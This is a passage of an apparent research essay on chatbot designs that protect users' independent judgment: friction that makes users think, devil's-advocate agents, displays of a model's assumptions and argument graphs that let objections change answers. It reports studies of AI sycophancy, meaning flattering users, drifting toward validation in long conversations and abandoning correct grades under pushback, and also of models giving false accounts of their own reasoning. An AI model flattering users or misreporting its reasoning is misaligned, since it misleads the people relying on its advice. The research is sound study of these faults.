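| Replies only with Socratic questions | 2.25 |
| Requires a prompt of at least 20 words and replies at about half its length | 1.92 |
| Replies with one sentence at a time | 1.38 |
| Shows its reply for 15 seconds, then hides it again | 1.21 |
| Makes users draft their own answer before it replies | 1.04 |
| Blurs its reply unless users hold down four keys at once | 1.00 |

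All six versions also raised workload and took longer than the ordinary chatbot. Writing without AI was faster on average than using them, and it raised felt ownership by 2.71. For these short paragraphs, it was the better choice for someone who wanted both speed and ownership.

Felt ownership is also only a rough measure of how much people think. Making people hold down four keys increased their sense of ownership, though this mainly made the text hard to copy. *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* (2026), a study of professional preparation work, found that people felt less ownership in every version with AI support, even though they felt about as much control over their decisions as they did without it.

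Memory bears more directly on epistemic autonomy, since people can hardly explain a conclusion if they have forgotten the reasons for it. After a break spent doing arithmetic, participants recalled 38% of what they had written with the ordinary chatbot and 88% of what they had written alone. The version of the chatbot that only asked questions raised recall by 40 percentage points.

Drafting an answer first was the only obstacle that did not significantly improve recall. Chen and Gero suggest that people could still adopt the chatbot's finished prose after contributing an idea. Similarly, a user who commits to a view about the brother in the first turn might stop thinking in the second.

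The questions that helped most also annoyed people who had already made up their minds. One participant wanted material to support an argument and kept getting more questions. Many participants wanted a chatbot that could switch between questions and direct help. That preference is awkward in the brother's case, because a user who has decided on the break will want help with the wording just when they may most need the questions.

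### Arguing the other side

Groups have long used devil's advocates to stop members from agreeing too quickly. *Enacting Constructive Conflicts with AI Agents to Enhance Reconsideration* (Han and Martelaro, 2026) cites research showing that people in this role struggle to argue points they don't believe and that their colleagues may come to dislike them. An AI agent can play the role without risking friendships.

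Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking*, tested such an agent in 12 online groups of four. Each group had three "seniors" and one "junior", and the seniors believed they would decide whether the junior got a bonus. Each group held two discussions, one about which employee to promote and one about which firm to hire. In one of the two, the agent posted a counterargument about every eight messages.

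Satisfaction with the decision rose from 5.31 to 5.89 on a seven-point scale, and satisfaction with the process rose too. Workload did not increase significantly. But juniors did not feel significantly safer speaking up, and they still felt much less safe than seniors. Lee and colleagues did not measure whether the groups made better decisions. They cite an experiment by Chiang and colleagues as a basis for their system, and Han and Martelaro describe that experiment as finding better decisions under the right conditions.

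Han and Martelaro tested a harsher agent on 45 design students, who were redesigning a city website for reporting problems such as potholes. After a first draft, some students reflected on their own, and others worked through written guidance on conflicts between the people affected. The rest received eight objections in two rounds from the agent, which the researchers had designed to sound adversarial. Each objection took the viewpoint of someone with a stake in the website.

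Students who used the agent and students who used the written guidance both reported reconsidering more, and made more improvements, than students who reflected alone. Much of the benefit may therefore come from telling students where to look for conflict, which doesn't require an argumentative AI. But the agent led students to generate and discard more ideas than the written guidance did.

Neither experiment shows how people would react to such opposition in private. Buçinca and colleagues cite evidence that unrequested advice against someone's first idea can provoke reactance, in which people resist because they feel pushed. This is one reason to let users choose when to ask for the AI's view. Lee and colleagues' participants rated the agent a lukewarm 4.12 out of 7, and the researchers advise designers to watch how often it interrupts. Han and Martelaro let students discard objections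 and choose which parts of a design to expose to the second round. That control should reduce irritation, but it would also let a user dismiss every point in the brother's favour.

### What the effort costs

People use AI systems largely to save effort, so an interface that requires some effort from them has to make it worthwhile. In the experiment on meals, people who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong. A company that chose its design by user ratings could therefore end up with one that protects users less.

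Users also adapt to obstacles, and their extra effort can go into getting past them rather than into thinking. When Chen and Gero's chatbot rejected short prompts, one participant padded them with strings of repeated letters, and another pasted in the chatbot's earlier replies. A third complained about having to enter 100 words to get 50 back.

The benefits may also go mostly to people who need them least. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in this trait. Among people low in it, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which was not statistically significant. Both groups gained by similar amounts on the easier question of which ingredient to remove, so the inequality seems to depend on how demanding the task is.

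Defenders of friction can reply that ready-made answers also take effort to use. In *ChatGPT, what am I missing?*, people who received a complete AI analysis at the start reported the highest effort of any group, because they had to read it in addition to the case file.

Better design may also make stopping to think less of a burden. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), an AI system predicted what a person would probably choose and explained how its own choice differed, so the person got a comparison without having to write down an answer first. In an experiment with 628 people, these explanations improved people's ability to decide without help more than ordinary explanations did, with no loss of accuracy.

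Another option is to let users turn friction on and off, as with the study mode that OpenAI added to ChatGPT in July 2025. This respects their time, but the people who enjoy thinking are probably the most likely to turn it on.

### Long conversations about personal matters

These experiments cover meals, shortlists, plans, short paragraphs and a city website. Danry and colleagues used divisive statements, but asked people to judge the logic of one statement at a time. None of the experiments followed a person through a long conversation about a decision in their own life.

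*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026), which studies AI help with writing about gratitude, is the closest in subject. People found it easier to write together with the AI, but the text felt more their own when the AI only supported their writing. Among those who wrote together with the AI, people who accepted more of its suggestions felt less in control. This suggests that the trade-off between ease and ownership extends to personal material, though it offers little evidence on whether people would question a belief.

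The other results may not apply to advice about quarrels. In the experiment on meals, people's own judgment was a useful check on the AI, since those without AI did best on the questions where it was wrong. In a quarrel, the user's first opinion may be wrong. Asking for that opinion before giving advice would also tell a sycophantic system what to agree with, which is how the feedback loop that Chandra and colleagues simulated begins.

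Forcing users to think can also direct their effort to the wrong question. At turn forty, a chatbot could require the user to draft the last message to the brother before it would write one. The user would work hard, feel that the words were their own and remember them well, without asking whether the money was a gift. An interruption would have been more useful when the conversation turned from whether to cut him off to how to do it, but the devices in these experiments appeared according to fixed rules and did not detect changes in the question.

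## The case for showing framing and assumptions

An interruption at turn twenty-five would help the user with the brother only if they knew what to question. By then, the story about the money is far up the screen. The early choice to treat the quarrel as one about boundaries has shaped every reply since, but no later reply repeats it. No reply states the assumption that the money was a loan, because the user and the system both already talk as if it were. Designers who favour displays argue that users cannot dispute what they cannot see, so they would write down the framing and assumptions and keep them in view.

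Asking the chatbot is a poor substitute, as Allan Brooks found. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* that language models often give convincing but false explanations of how they arrived at an answer.

A display could show any of these:

- What the model assumes about the user, for instance that they want comfort more than information. Researchers look for this in the model's internal activity, or ask the model to state it.
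- What an answer takes for granted about the world, for instance that the money was a loan. This has to come from comparing the answer with what the user actually said.
- What the conversation has settled and what it has left open, for instance whether the user has decided to cut the brother off. This comes from the transcript.

### A dashboard of guesses about the user

Chen and colleagues built an early display of this kind, TalkTuner, on a version of Meta's Llama 2. They trained simple classifiers, called linear probes, to read the model's estimates of a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from its internal activity. A panel beside the chat shows each estimate with a confidence percentage. If the user changes an estimate, the system alters the internal activity to match and regenerates its answer.

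In one test, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii. When the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed that no direct flights were available. A user who saw only the second answer would have had no reason to suspect that it depended on a guess about their income.

Nineteen people tried the panel. They appreciated seeing the guesses, which helped them notice biased answers and gave them a greater sense of control. Most had science or technology backgrounds, so other users might find the panel less helpful. It also covers only demographic traits, while the advice about the brother depends more on what the system assumes the user wants.

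### Asking the model what it assumes

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (Cheng, Sieh and colleagues, 2026) studies models' assumptions about what users want. The hypothesis is that models flatter partly because they overestimate how often people want reassurance and underestimate how often they want information. Myra Cheng also led the earlier experiments with agreeable and critical chatbots.

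The simplest method is to ask the model, before it replies, to describe its three most likely pictures of the user and give each a probability. When a user wrote about feeling left out of a friend's wedding, one Llama model gave a probability of 0.5 that the user was hurt and seeking validation, 0.3 that they were confused and seeking an explanation, and 0.2 that they were angry and seeking empathy.

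To make comparisons, Cheng and colleagues also had models score nine assumptions from 0 to 1. They expected six to increase sycophancy: that the user is right, knows more about the situation than the model, or wants validation, emotional support, companionship or a sense of belonging. They expected the other three to reduce it: that the user wants information and guidance, practical help, or an objective view.

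On questions about personal problems and quarrels, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the models' descriptions of users. The word "validation" appeared in about 26% of the assumptions, compared with 2% for a sample of general chats.

Cheng and colleagues then gave three models eight real transcripts, each more than 500 turns long, from six people who had suffered severe harm in delusional spirals. For GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the scores for the assumptions linked to sycophancy rose as the conversations went on. For a Llama model, both groups of scores fell, possibly because it handled long texts less well. With the first two models, a display that updated at every turn might have made the drift visible as it happened.

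### Changing the assumption to change the answer

A model could describe its user in these terms without the description having any effect on its reply. To test for an effect, Cheng and colleagues trained probes on two Llama models. Let **h** be the list of numbers that represents a prompt inside the model. A probe predicts the score for one assumption, say that the user wants emotional support, as

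score = **v** · **h** + b,

where b is a constant and **v** is the direction in which the predicted score rises. While the model writes its reply, the researchers replace its internal state **h** with **h** + α**v**. A positive α strengthens the assumption and a negative α weakens it.

The researchers rated the replies from 1 to 5 on three kinds of sycophancy: emotional validation, hedging, and acceptance of the user's framing. Strengthening the assumptions linked to sycophancy made replies more validating and more hedged. Strengthening the assumptions that the user wanted information or practical help made replies less validating and slightly less accepting of the user's framing. But strengthening the assumption that the user wanted objectivity had the wrong effect, making replies more hedged.

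Cheng and colleagues also steered the models directly against sycophancy. This reduced sycophancy about as much as steering the assumptions did, but it lowered a general measure of answer quality by more than half in the worst case, compared with about 10% for steering the assumptions. They did not steer GPT-4o or Gemini, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier. For the user with the brother, the results suggest that correcting "you want reassurance" would make the replies less soothing, but might do little to make them challenge the idea that boundaries are the real issue.

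Ordinary users cannot directly adjust a model's internal state, but they can type a correction. The researchers added instructions such as "Assume the user is not seeking emotional support" to 300 prompts and compared the effects with those of the opposite instructions. Scores from all but two probes differed in the expected direction. Typed corrections therefore seem to affect the model's internal state, although this test did not measure whether they improved its replies.

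Many users might want to make that correction. Cheng and colleagues collected questions worded to invite reassurance, such as asking whether an email sounds okay. When people judged what the asker wanted from another person, 94% of their answers were comfort or encouragement, compared with 58% when people imagined putting the same questions to an AI system. The study worded its own question differently for the two groups, which may account for part of the gap. What people say they expect may also differ from what they like, since participants in Cheng's earlier experiments rated the agreeable chatbot higher.

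### What an answer takes for granted

Programmers face a similar problem when they ask an AI system for code and leave out details. *AssumptionMiner* (Wu, 2026) defines an implicit assumption by three conditions: the request does not state it, the code behaves as if it were true, and a different choice would also satisfy the request but produce meaningfully different code. For example, if a programmer asks for a login system without saying how to store passwords, the model might choose MD5, an outdated method that attackers can break.

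AssumptionMiner records each such choice with a description, category, severity rating, alternatives and the lines of code it affects. The programmer can confirm the choice or change it, for example from MD5 to the safer bcrypt, and the system then rewrites only the affected lines.

Wu tested the system on 180 programming tasks with 676 listed assumptions, scoring it on a scale where 1 means finding every listed assumption and adding none. The best combination of open models scored 0.82 for finding assumptions of the right category, but only 0.66 when it also had to identify the specific choice. GPT-4o scored higher, but it had drafted the list of assumptions used for scoring. The systems missed some assumptions that left little trace in the code, such as storing user accounts only in temporary memory. They also invented some, such as a rule that login tokens expire after an hour.

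Revisions also caused problems. Rewriting only the affected lines changed less code than the alternatives, but just 83% of the revised programs were valid code, compared with 100% for methods that reworked the whole program. This was mainly because changing one assumption could break code that depended on another.

Wu's definition applies to conversation almost unchanged. The user never said the money was a loan, but the advice relies on that assumption and would be different if the money had been a gift. Listing the alternatives should also help, because it is easier to pick "gift" from a list than to think of it during an argument about boundaries.

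Checking the result of a correction is much harder in a conversation than in code. A programmer can inspect finished code and run it, and a compiler rejects a program whose parts no longer fit together. A chat system has no comparable check to catch advice that still mentions the brother's broken promise after the user has struck out the loan. It would therefore need to review everything that depended on a corrected item, including its own earlier replies.

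A bare list of assumptions also doesn't tell users why each one matters. In *Talking About the Assumption in the Room*, Mothilal, Lalani and colleagues (2025) treat an assumption as a premise that supports a conclusion, so the conclusion is weaker if the premise is false. They interviewed 22 people who work on machine learning and found that even these professionals tended to deal with assumptions reactively and record them vaguely. By this account, each assumption should be listed with the piece of advice it supports.

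### What the conversation has settled

*Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes CONSIDER, a prototype for discussing divisive moral issues such as abortion and immigration. CONSIDER first asks the user what they believe, why, and how strongly, then writes a summary for the user to confirm or amend. A separate AI agent uses the confirmed summary to write an opposing position before the debate begins. This is meant to stop the opponent from gradually adopting the user's wording and assumptions.

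After the debate, another model summarises where the two sides agreed and disagreed, and which points they never discussed but might agree on. The user also sees an assessment of how much they acknowledged uncertainty and which moral concerns, such as fairness or harm, featured most.

The early summary could narrow the user's thinking. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues warn that people who use the tool repeatedly may adopt its vocabulary and framing in place of their own. They say that letting users amend the summary is only a partial safeguard. The user with the brother might well confirm "You want to protect your boundaries" because it sounds wiser than "I'm angry about the money."

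The summary would also need to come earlier. CONSIDER's final summary comes after the debate, and by then the user with the brother may have sent the last message. A running summary, or one that appears whenever the subject changes, would come early enough to be useful.

Razeghi (2026), in *Human–AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI*, proposes a decision procedure that keeps unresolved disagreement on the record, including disagreement between a person and an AI system. It is meant for important decisions in fields such as law and public policy. People and the system list several interpretations of the situation, record the values and facts each one relies on, compare them, choose one without erasing the remaining doubts, and log who authorised the decision.

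Few people would go through all that for a family quarrel, but preserving disagreement is useful on its own. Suppose the user says at turn twelve that family matters more to them than this. The system acknowledges the point and carries on, and by turn twenty-five the point has dropped out of the conversation. A line saying "Still open: how much weight to give to family" would keep the objection visible, so the user wouldn't have to raise it again.

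### A summary of the quarrel

At turn twenty-five, when the talk has moved on to telling the parents, a summary for the user might look like this:

| What the advice relies on | Where it comes from | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| You gave your brother 3,000 dollars and he has not paid it back | Stated by you | There is a real grievance |
| He has let you down before | Stated by you | This may be part of a pattern |
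| The money was a loan | Inferred by the model | He broke a promise |
| This is mainly about your boundaries | Inferred by the model | Distance is a good solution |
| You have decided to cut him off | Inferred by the model | The next step is telling your parents |
| He knows you expect the money back | Unsupported | He is ignoring you on purpose |

*Still open: how much weight to give to family.*

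Suppose the user changes the third line to "We never discussed whether he would pay it back." The advice so far has been that the brother broke his word, that this fits a pattern, and that the user should plan what to tell the parents. After the correction, there is no basis for saying he broke a promise, and even less reason to think he is ignoring the user on purpose. The earlier disappointments still count, so the user may still have good reasons to keep a distance. But the sensible next step is to ask the brother what he thought the money was before talking to the parents.

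If the user instead adds that the brother promised in writing to repay the money by June, the original criticism becomes stronger, so showing assumptions does not necessarily favour reconciliation.

The user has more authority over some lines than others. They know whether they have made up their mind, but confirming a claim about what the brother believes does not make it true. If they confirm the last line of the table without giving a reason, the system should relabel it "stated by you" and still treat it as uncertain. Otherwise, users could edit the summary until nothing in it favoured the brother, and the display would become another way for the system to agree with them.

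### What users have tested

*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of separating what people said from what a model inferred. The researchers built software that analyses a person's ChatGPT history, infers things about them, and links each inference to the messages behind it. Eighteen regular users rated 215 inferences about themselves and judged 77% of them accurate. On average they felt more curious than distressed, although 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

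The errors show why the links to source messages matter. In one case, the software treated a detail from a job description that a participant had pasted in as a fact about the participant. In another, it inferred a habit from a single request, and the participant wanted to be able to reply, "I only asked you one time." But the software made its own inferences, so the ratings do not show what ChatGPT had assumed about these people. Monteiro and colleagues also did not test whether correcting an inference would improve ChatGPT's answers.

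Other researchers have tested displays of the model's own traits. For *Neural Transparency* (2025), Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn recruited eighty people to design a chatbot for emotional support and showed some of them predictions of its personality. *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration* (2026) reports that a diagram of the model's traits helped people judge how its behaviour drifted during a conversation. Such a diagram might show the user with the brother that the model was becoming more flattering, but it would not show them that the loan was an assumption.

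The more ambitious displays have less evidence behind them. Cheng and colleagues leave it to future work to show users the model's stated assumptions, and Wu has not yet studied whether AssumptionMiner helps programmers make better decisions. Sixteen experts tried CONSIDER at a seminar in February 2026 and discussed its risks, but Hohnen-Ford and colleagues have not measured its effects. Razeghi's proposal is purely conceptual.

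### When the display is wrong

The assumption a model states may not be the one that produced its answer. If it were, weakening that assumption inside the model should also lower the score the model states for it. In the steering experiments, stated scores shifted as expected for 17 of 27 probes on the larger Llama model and only 15 of 36 on the smaller one. Cheng and colleagues also caution that a probe may track a related feature of the language, so even reading the model's internal activity does not guarantee the right explanation.

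Asking a model for its assumptions about the user can affect its reply. In some cases, replies were more sycophantic when the model had scored those assumptions first. Designers might avoid this by generating the display of assumptions separately from the reply, but they would need to check that the display still described the reply the user saw.

Users can run a rough test by changing an item and seeing whether the advice changes. If they strike out the loan and the advice stays the same, either the loan never mattered or the system did not use the correction, and they cannot tell which. Razeghi uses the term "false transparency" for explanations and dashboards that look open but give people no way to challenge what is behind them. A panel that accepts corrections but does not use them would fit that description.

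A summary can also leave out the most important item. AssumptionMiner missed assumptions even in short programs, where it could examine every line. In a conversation, the model that never asked about the brother's view may also write the summary, and it could easily miss that question again.

A partial remedy would be to adapt CONSIDER's category for points that the two sides never discussed. A summary of the quarrel could include a line for each person involved, showing what the conversation had established about their side. The brother's line would be empty, so the user could see that something was missing even if the model had not generated the word "gift".

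## The case for answers that an objection can change

When a user strikes out "the money was a loan", a chatbot can thank them for the correction and still give much the same advice. Nothing in an ordinary chatbot guarantees that a corrected fact will affect the next reply. Some computer scientists, many of them at Imperial College London, think a challenge is meaningless unless the system can use it to recompute and revise its answer. They want the system to build each answer from separate arguments, so that a fixed rule determines what happens to the conclusion when one argument fails.

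### What a system needs in order to revise

*Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) sets out four requirements for contestable AI. The system must explain its output or its reasoning, and the challenger must offer grounds for objecting. The two must be able to interact, ideally over several exchanges. Finally, the system needs a method of redress, meaning a way to change its decision-making after an objection succeeds. Most tools for explaining AI decisions offer a single explanation and no redress.

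In one example, a program lends only to people in continuous employment, which it defines as having a job and no career breaks. Someone refused a loan because they took parental leave could object to the refusal, to the treatment of their leave as a career break, or to the rule for all applicants. To make the second objection, they need an explanation that shows the rule, because being told only that career breaks counted against them would not reveal how. One remedy might be to add an exception for parental leave.

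The user with the brother could likewise reject the advice to cut him off, the inference that an unpaid sum means a broken promise, or the system's general habit of treating family quarrels as boundary problems. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (2026) explores the third kind of objection in medicine, where correcting a general set of arguments about treating a brain cancer can improve later recommendations. Such general corrections make less sense for private quarrels, since one user's story about a brother is no reason to change the advice other people get.

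Leofante and colleagues argue that computational argumentation suits all four requirements. This branch of AI represents information as arguments that support or attack one another, and uses rules to determine which conclusions to accept.

### How an argument graph produces a score

An argument graph is a diagram of claims joined by links of support and attack. Each argument has a base score between 0 and 1, which expresses how strong it is before anyone considers the arguments for and against it. A rule then computes its final strength. A common one is DF-QuAD, short for "discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate", which works from the outer arguments inwards:

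1. An argument with no supporters or attackers keeps its base score.
2. For any other argument, the rule combines the strengths of its supporters into one number, S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…, and does the same for its attackers to get A. With no supporters, S is 0, and with no attackers, A is 0.
3. If S is at least as large as A, the argument's strength is v + (1 − v)(S − A), where v is its base score. If A is larger, its strength is v − v(A − S).

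Net support therefore moves the score part of the way to 1, and net attack moves it part of the way to 0.

Suppose the claim is "You should cut off your brother", with a neutral base score of 0.5. The argument "He broke a promise to repay you" supports it with a strength of 0.8, and "A break would be hard to undo" attacks it with a strength of 0.4. The claim's strength is then 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.7. If the system recommends anything that scores above 0.5, it recommends the break.

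The user now objects that they and the brother never discussed repayment. The system adds this as an attack on the broken-promise argument, with a score of 0.75, which lowers that argument's score to 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.2. The attack on the main claim is now stronger than the support, so the claim's score falls to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.4, and the system stops recommending the break.

A weak objection has less effect. If the system had scored the user's point at 0.1, the promise would have fallen only to 0.72 and the claim to 0.66. A good objection can also leave the verdict unchanged when other reasons support it. With a second supporter, "He has let you down before", at 0.5, the claim starts at 0.75 and falls only to 0.6 after the objection about repayment.

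### Language models that write the graph

Building such graphs by hand takes a lot of work. Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, had language models do it. The model first writes one argument for a claim and one against it. In a deeper version, it also writes arguments for and against each of those. In response to a second prompt, it rates its confidence in each argument, and these ratings become the base scores. DF-QuAD then computes the claim's final score, and the verdict is "true" if that score is above 0.5.

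In one example, the model Mixtral wrongly classified a claim as false because it had given a fallacious counterargument a score of 0.9. Lowering that score to 0.5 changed the verdict to "true".

Freedman and colleagues tested seven models on 1,500 claims about common misconceptions, general reasoning and medicine. Half of the claims were true, so guessing would have scored 50%. These are averages over the models and subjects, with one layer of arguments:

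| Method | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|
| The model reasons step by step, then answers | 68% |
| The model answers directly | 66% |
| Argument graph that starts from the model's own confidence in the claim | 66% |
| Argument graph that starts from a neutral 0.5 | 60% |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that their method performs comparably to step-by-step reasoning. This holds for the better version of the graph, but that version starts from the model's unexplained estimate of whether the claim is true, which a user cannot contest by argument. When the answer depends only on the arguments, accuracy drops by about six points. Adding a second layer of arguments made little difference.

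The models date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones probably write better arguments, but they also answer better without a graph, so the gap may remain. GPT-4o, the most powerful model in the experiment, got 85% of the medical claims right when it answered directly, 83% with the better graph and 74% with the neutral one.

The case for the graph rests more on what happens after the verdict. The arguments and scores in the graph determine the verdict, whereas a model's account of its own assumptions may have little to do with its answer. Freedman and colleagues also prove that, under DF-QuAD, strengthening an argument for a claim never lowers the claim's score, and strengthening an argument against it never raises the score.

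This guarantee still allows an objection to have no effect. If the case for cutting off the brother included another supporting argument with a strength of 1, the combined support would be 1 whether the broken promise scored 0.8 or 0.2. Freedman and colleagues point to a different rule, the quadratic energy model, that satisfies stricter versions of the guarantee.

### Working out what would have to change

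A user who disagrees with a verdict may not know which part of the graph to challenge. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) start from the score a person wants and work out how the graph would have to change to produce it. Earlier research did this by changing base scores. Yin and colleagues instead give each link a weight from 0 to 1, which multiplies the strength of the argument passing through it.

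They describe a base score as the prior belief in an argument and a weight as its relevance to the discussion. In the brother's case, learning that the money was a gift should lower the score of "He broke a promise", while saying "family matters more to me than this" should lower the weight of the link from that promise to cutting him off.

The method first finds which scores are possible. In the graph with one supporter and one attacker, ignoring the promise gives the claim a score of 0.3 and ignoring the attacker gives 0.9, so no change of weights can take the score outside that range. The method then measures how sensitive the score is to each link. A small change in the weight of the promise moves the score twice as far as the same change in the weight of the attack. Finally, an algorithm gradually adjusts the weights until the score is within 0.01 of the target. Halving the weight of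 the promise, for example, would bring the score to exactly 0.5.

The algorithm always reached its target on randomly generated graphs of 10 to 100 arguments, in less than 1.5 seconds on average. Yin and colleagues set each target at the midpoint of the possible range, so a solution always existed. The experiments did not involve people or real disputes.

The main example is a film that a recommender system scores at 0.827 and a user would score at 0.3. The user is the authority on their own taste, so it makes sense to adjust the system's weights to match their score. But someone who has already decided to cut off a brother could use the same method to find which reasons to exaggerate. It would be safer to show only how sensitive the advice is to each reason. The user would then learn that the advice depends mainly on a broken promise, and could check whether a promise had been broken.

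### A grade that students can challenge

An answer that changes after every objection is no more contestable than one that never changes. Hong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *My Grade is Wrong!*, tested for both faults with CAELF, a system that grades essays and lets students dispute the result.

In CAELF, two AI "teaching assistants", one inclined to praise and the other to criticise, discuss a student's essay. A "teacher" then collects their arguments into a graph that shows which ones attack which, without scores or supporting links. The teacher looks for a set of arguments that do not attack one another and that counter every attack from outside the set. If CAELF were applied to the quarrel with the brother, "He broke a promise" would be defeated by "Nobody agreed on repayment", unless "He promised in writing to pay by June" defeated that in turn. When a student objects, the assistants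 discuss the objection and the teacher updates the graph.

The researchers used 500 essays that people had graded on four criteria, such as the use of evidence. A separate chatbot played the student and disputed both right and wrong grades. The table averages the results over the four criteria. CAELF runs on GPT-4o-mini, and the second row shows that model without the framework.

| System | Right before the challenge | Right after it | Right grades it kept | Wrong grades it corrected |
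|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAELF | 68% | 65% | 84% | 43% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64% | 36% | 27% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 70% | 47% | 47% | 28% |

When challenged, the ordinary models changed most of their correct grades, while CAELF kept most of its correct grades and corrected more of its wrong ones than they did. But CAELF still kept more than half of its wrong grades, so a student with a justified complaint would usually have been turned down.

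On one criterion, how clearly the essay states its issue, CAELF's rates of keeping right grades and correcting wrong ones imply that 69% of grades were right after the challenge, but Hong and colleagues report 51%. CAELF outperforms the ordinary models on either figure. It is less clear that the graph explains the advantage, because the ordinary models graded alone, without assistants to discuss the essay or the objection. A chatbot instructed to disagree is also a poor substitute for a student, who may have a real point or may simply accept the grade.

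### Questions that test an argument

Users also need grounds for objecting, but people often sense that an argument is weak without being able to say why. Argumentation theorists have catalogued common patterns of reasoning, called argument schemes, and given each a standard set of critical questions that test whether an argument of that type holds. The best-known catalogue is by Douglas Walton and colleagues.

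Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2024), in *Critical Questions Generation*, illustrate the scheme called practical reasoning with an argument for raising the minimum wage. Applied to the brother, it looks like this:

- **Goal:** I want to stop being let down.
- **Means:** Cutting off my brother would achieve that.
- **Conclusion:** I should cut off my brother.

The scheme's critical questions include whether the user has other goals that conflict with this one, such as keeping the family together, and whether another action, such as never giving him money again, would achieve the goal. They also cover which action would work best, what consequences the break would have, and whether it is practical. A user who cannot answer these questions has a reason to hold off on accepting the conclusion, even if every premise is true.

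None of these questions is about whether the money was a gift, because they test the step from the goal to the action. Calvo Figueras and Agerri compared standard questions with ones written by language models and found that the standard ones were mostly about the connections between premises, while the model-written ones were more often about evidence and the meaning of terms. A question such as "What evidence is there that he agreed to pay you back?" could bring out the misunderstanding. A good system would probably need both standard and model-written questions.

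To measure how well models ask critical questions, Calvo Figueras and Agerri (2025), in *Benchmarking Critical Questions Generation*, collected 220 passages from debates and online discussions, with about 5,000 questions about them. Journalists and fact-checkers counted a question as useful if its answer could undermine an argument in the passage. Eleven models each wrote three questions for every passage in a test set. On average, 57% of the questions from the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were useful, compared with 42% from the worst. These scores are probably a little low, because the automatic marking gave no credit for questions unlike any that people had already judged.

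*Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task* (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which thirteen teams tried to do better. People checked the questions that the automatic marking could not match, and the winning system scored 67.6%. One example in the paper is a speech claiming that industry in rich countries had stopped earning enough to attract money. It was useful to ask whether something else could explain where the money went, but not whether the argument supported socialist policies.

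*ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025* (Favero, Frases and colleagues, 2025) describes the winning system, which used one model to write eight questions and another to choose the best three. In tests with small models, 56% of the questions were useful when three were picked at random, and 59% when the second model picked them. A perfect selector would have reached 94% from the same lists. The first model therefore usually wrote enough useful questions, but the second selected them only slightly better than chance.

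That is a serious weakness for a chatbot that can ask only one question before the conversation moves on. *Thinking Is Not Writing* (2026) describes a writing tutor, MAIKE, that uses the winners' design to choose a single question about a student's essay. MAIKE prioritizes questions about a weakness it has already diagnosed, then questions the student can answer without further research. "What did he say when he took the money?" would do well by both criteria.

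The competition dates from 2025, and current models may choose better. But a fact-checker's view that a question is useful also doesn't show whether it helps anyone. Calvo Figueras and Agerri cite more direct evidence from Musi and colleagues, whose chatbot asked users critical questions about news stories and made them better at identifying fallacious arguments. Those questions came from a prepared database, so the result shows that good questions can help, but not whether a model can supply them.

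A contestable chatbot would also have to answer such questions about its own advice. In *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), a judge model identifies the argumentation scheme behind another model's moral reasoning, adapts the standard questions for that scheme to the case, and puts them to that model. This could expose a weak step in the reasoning even when the user has no objection ready.

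### Keeping track of commitments

An argument graph can show how the reasons stand at turn twenty-five, but it doesn't stop a conversation from moving on before anyone has addressed them. To prevent this, researchers use dialogue rules, which Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) discuss in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*. The rules specify which moves each side may make, what those moves commit them to, what counts as relevant, and when the exchange ends. They vary with the conversation's purpose, since a disagreement about facts calls for inquiry and a choice between plans calls for deliberation.

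Suppose the conversation about the brother followed such rules and kept a public record of commitments. If the system said that the brother had broken his word, the record would list that as the system's claim. If the user asked why, the system would have to give a reason or withdraw the claim. The system also couldn't ignore the user's point about family, because the record would show an unanswered objection.

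The rules could also detect when the subject changed, which the interruptions in the earlier experiments did not. Planning what to tell the parents presupposes a decision to cut the brother off. If the record contained no such decision, the system would have to ask for one before helping with the plan.

Strict rules could make a chat feel like a court hearing. Many people talk about a quarrel to vent and would not want the system to hold them to every angry remark. A language model would also have to infer what each message committed its author to, and it could mistake "I'm done with him" for a decision.

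### Where the guarantees stop

The rules compute a verdict from whatever graph they receive. Mirsky and colleagues note that any formal guarantee depends on whether the system has extracted the arguments accurately and completely. *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026), a position paper in favour of such systems, calls extraction a core bottleneck. Like a summary, a graph could leave out the gift, and DF-QuAD would then compute a precise score from an incomplete set of arguments.

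The guarantee also covers only the score. In a conversation, a language model would still have to turn 0.4 into advice, and it could word that advice in a way that still supports the old conclusion.

The scores are often arbitrary. In *MArgE* (2025), a model chooses a verbal label for a claim and the software converts it to a fixed number, so "true" becomes 0.95. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) uses scores its designers picked by hand for an illustration, and any argument a reviewer adds starts at 0.85. Its formula also compresses the strengths of isolated arguments into a range from 0.50 to 0.73, so deleting an argument can matter more than modestly changing its score. Freedman and colleagues also chose their threshold of 0.5 for convenience and did not test or tune it.

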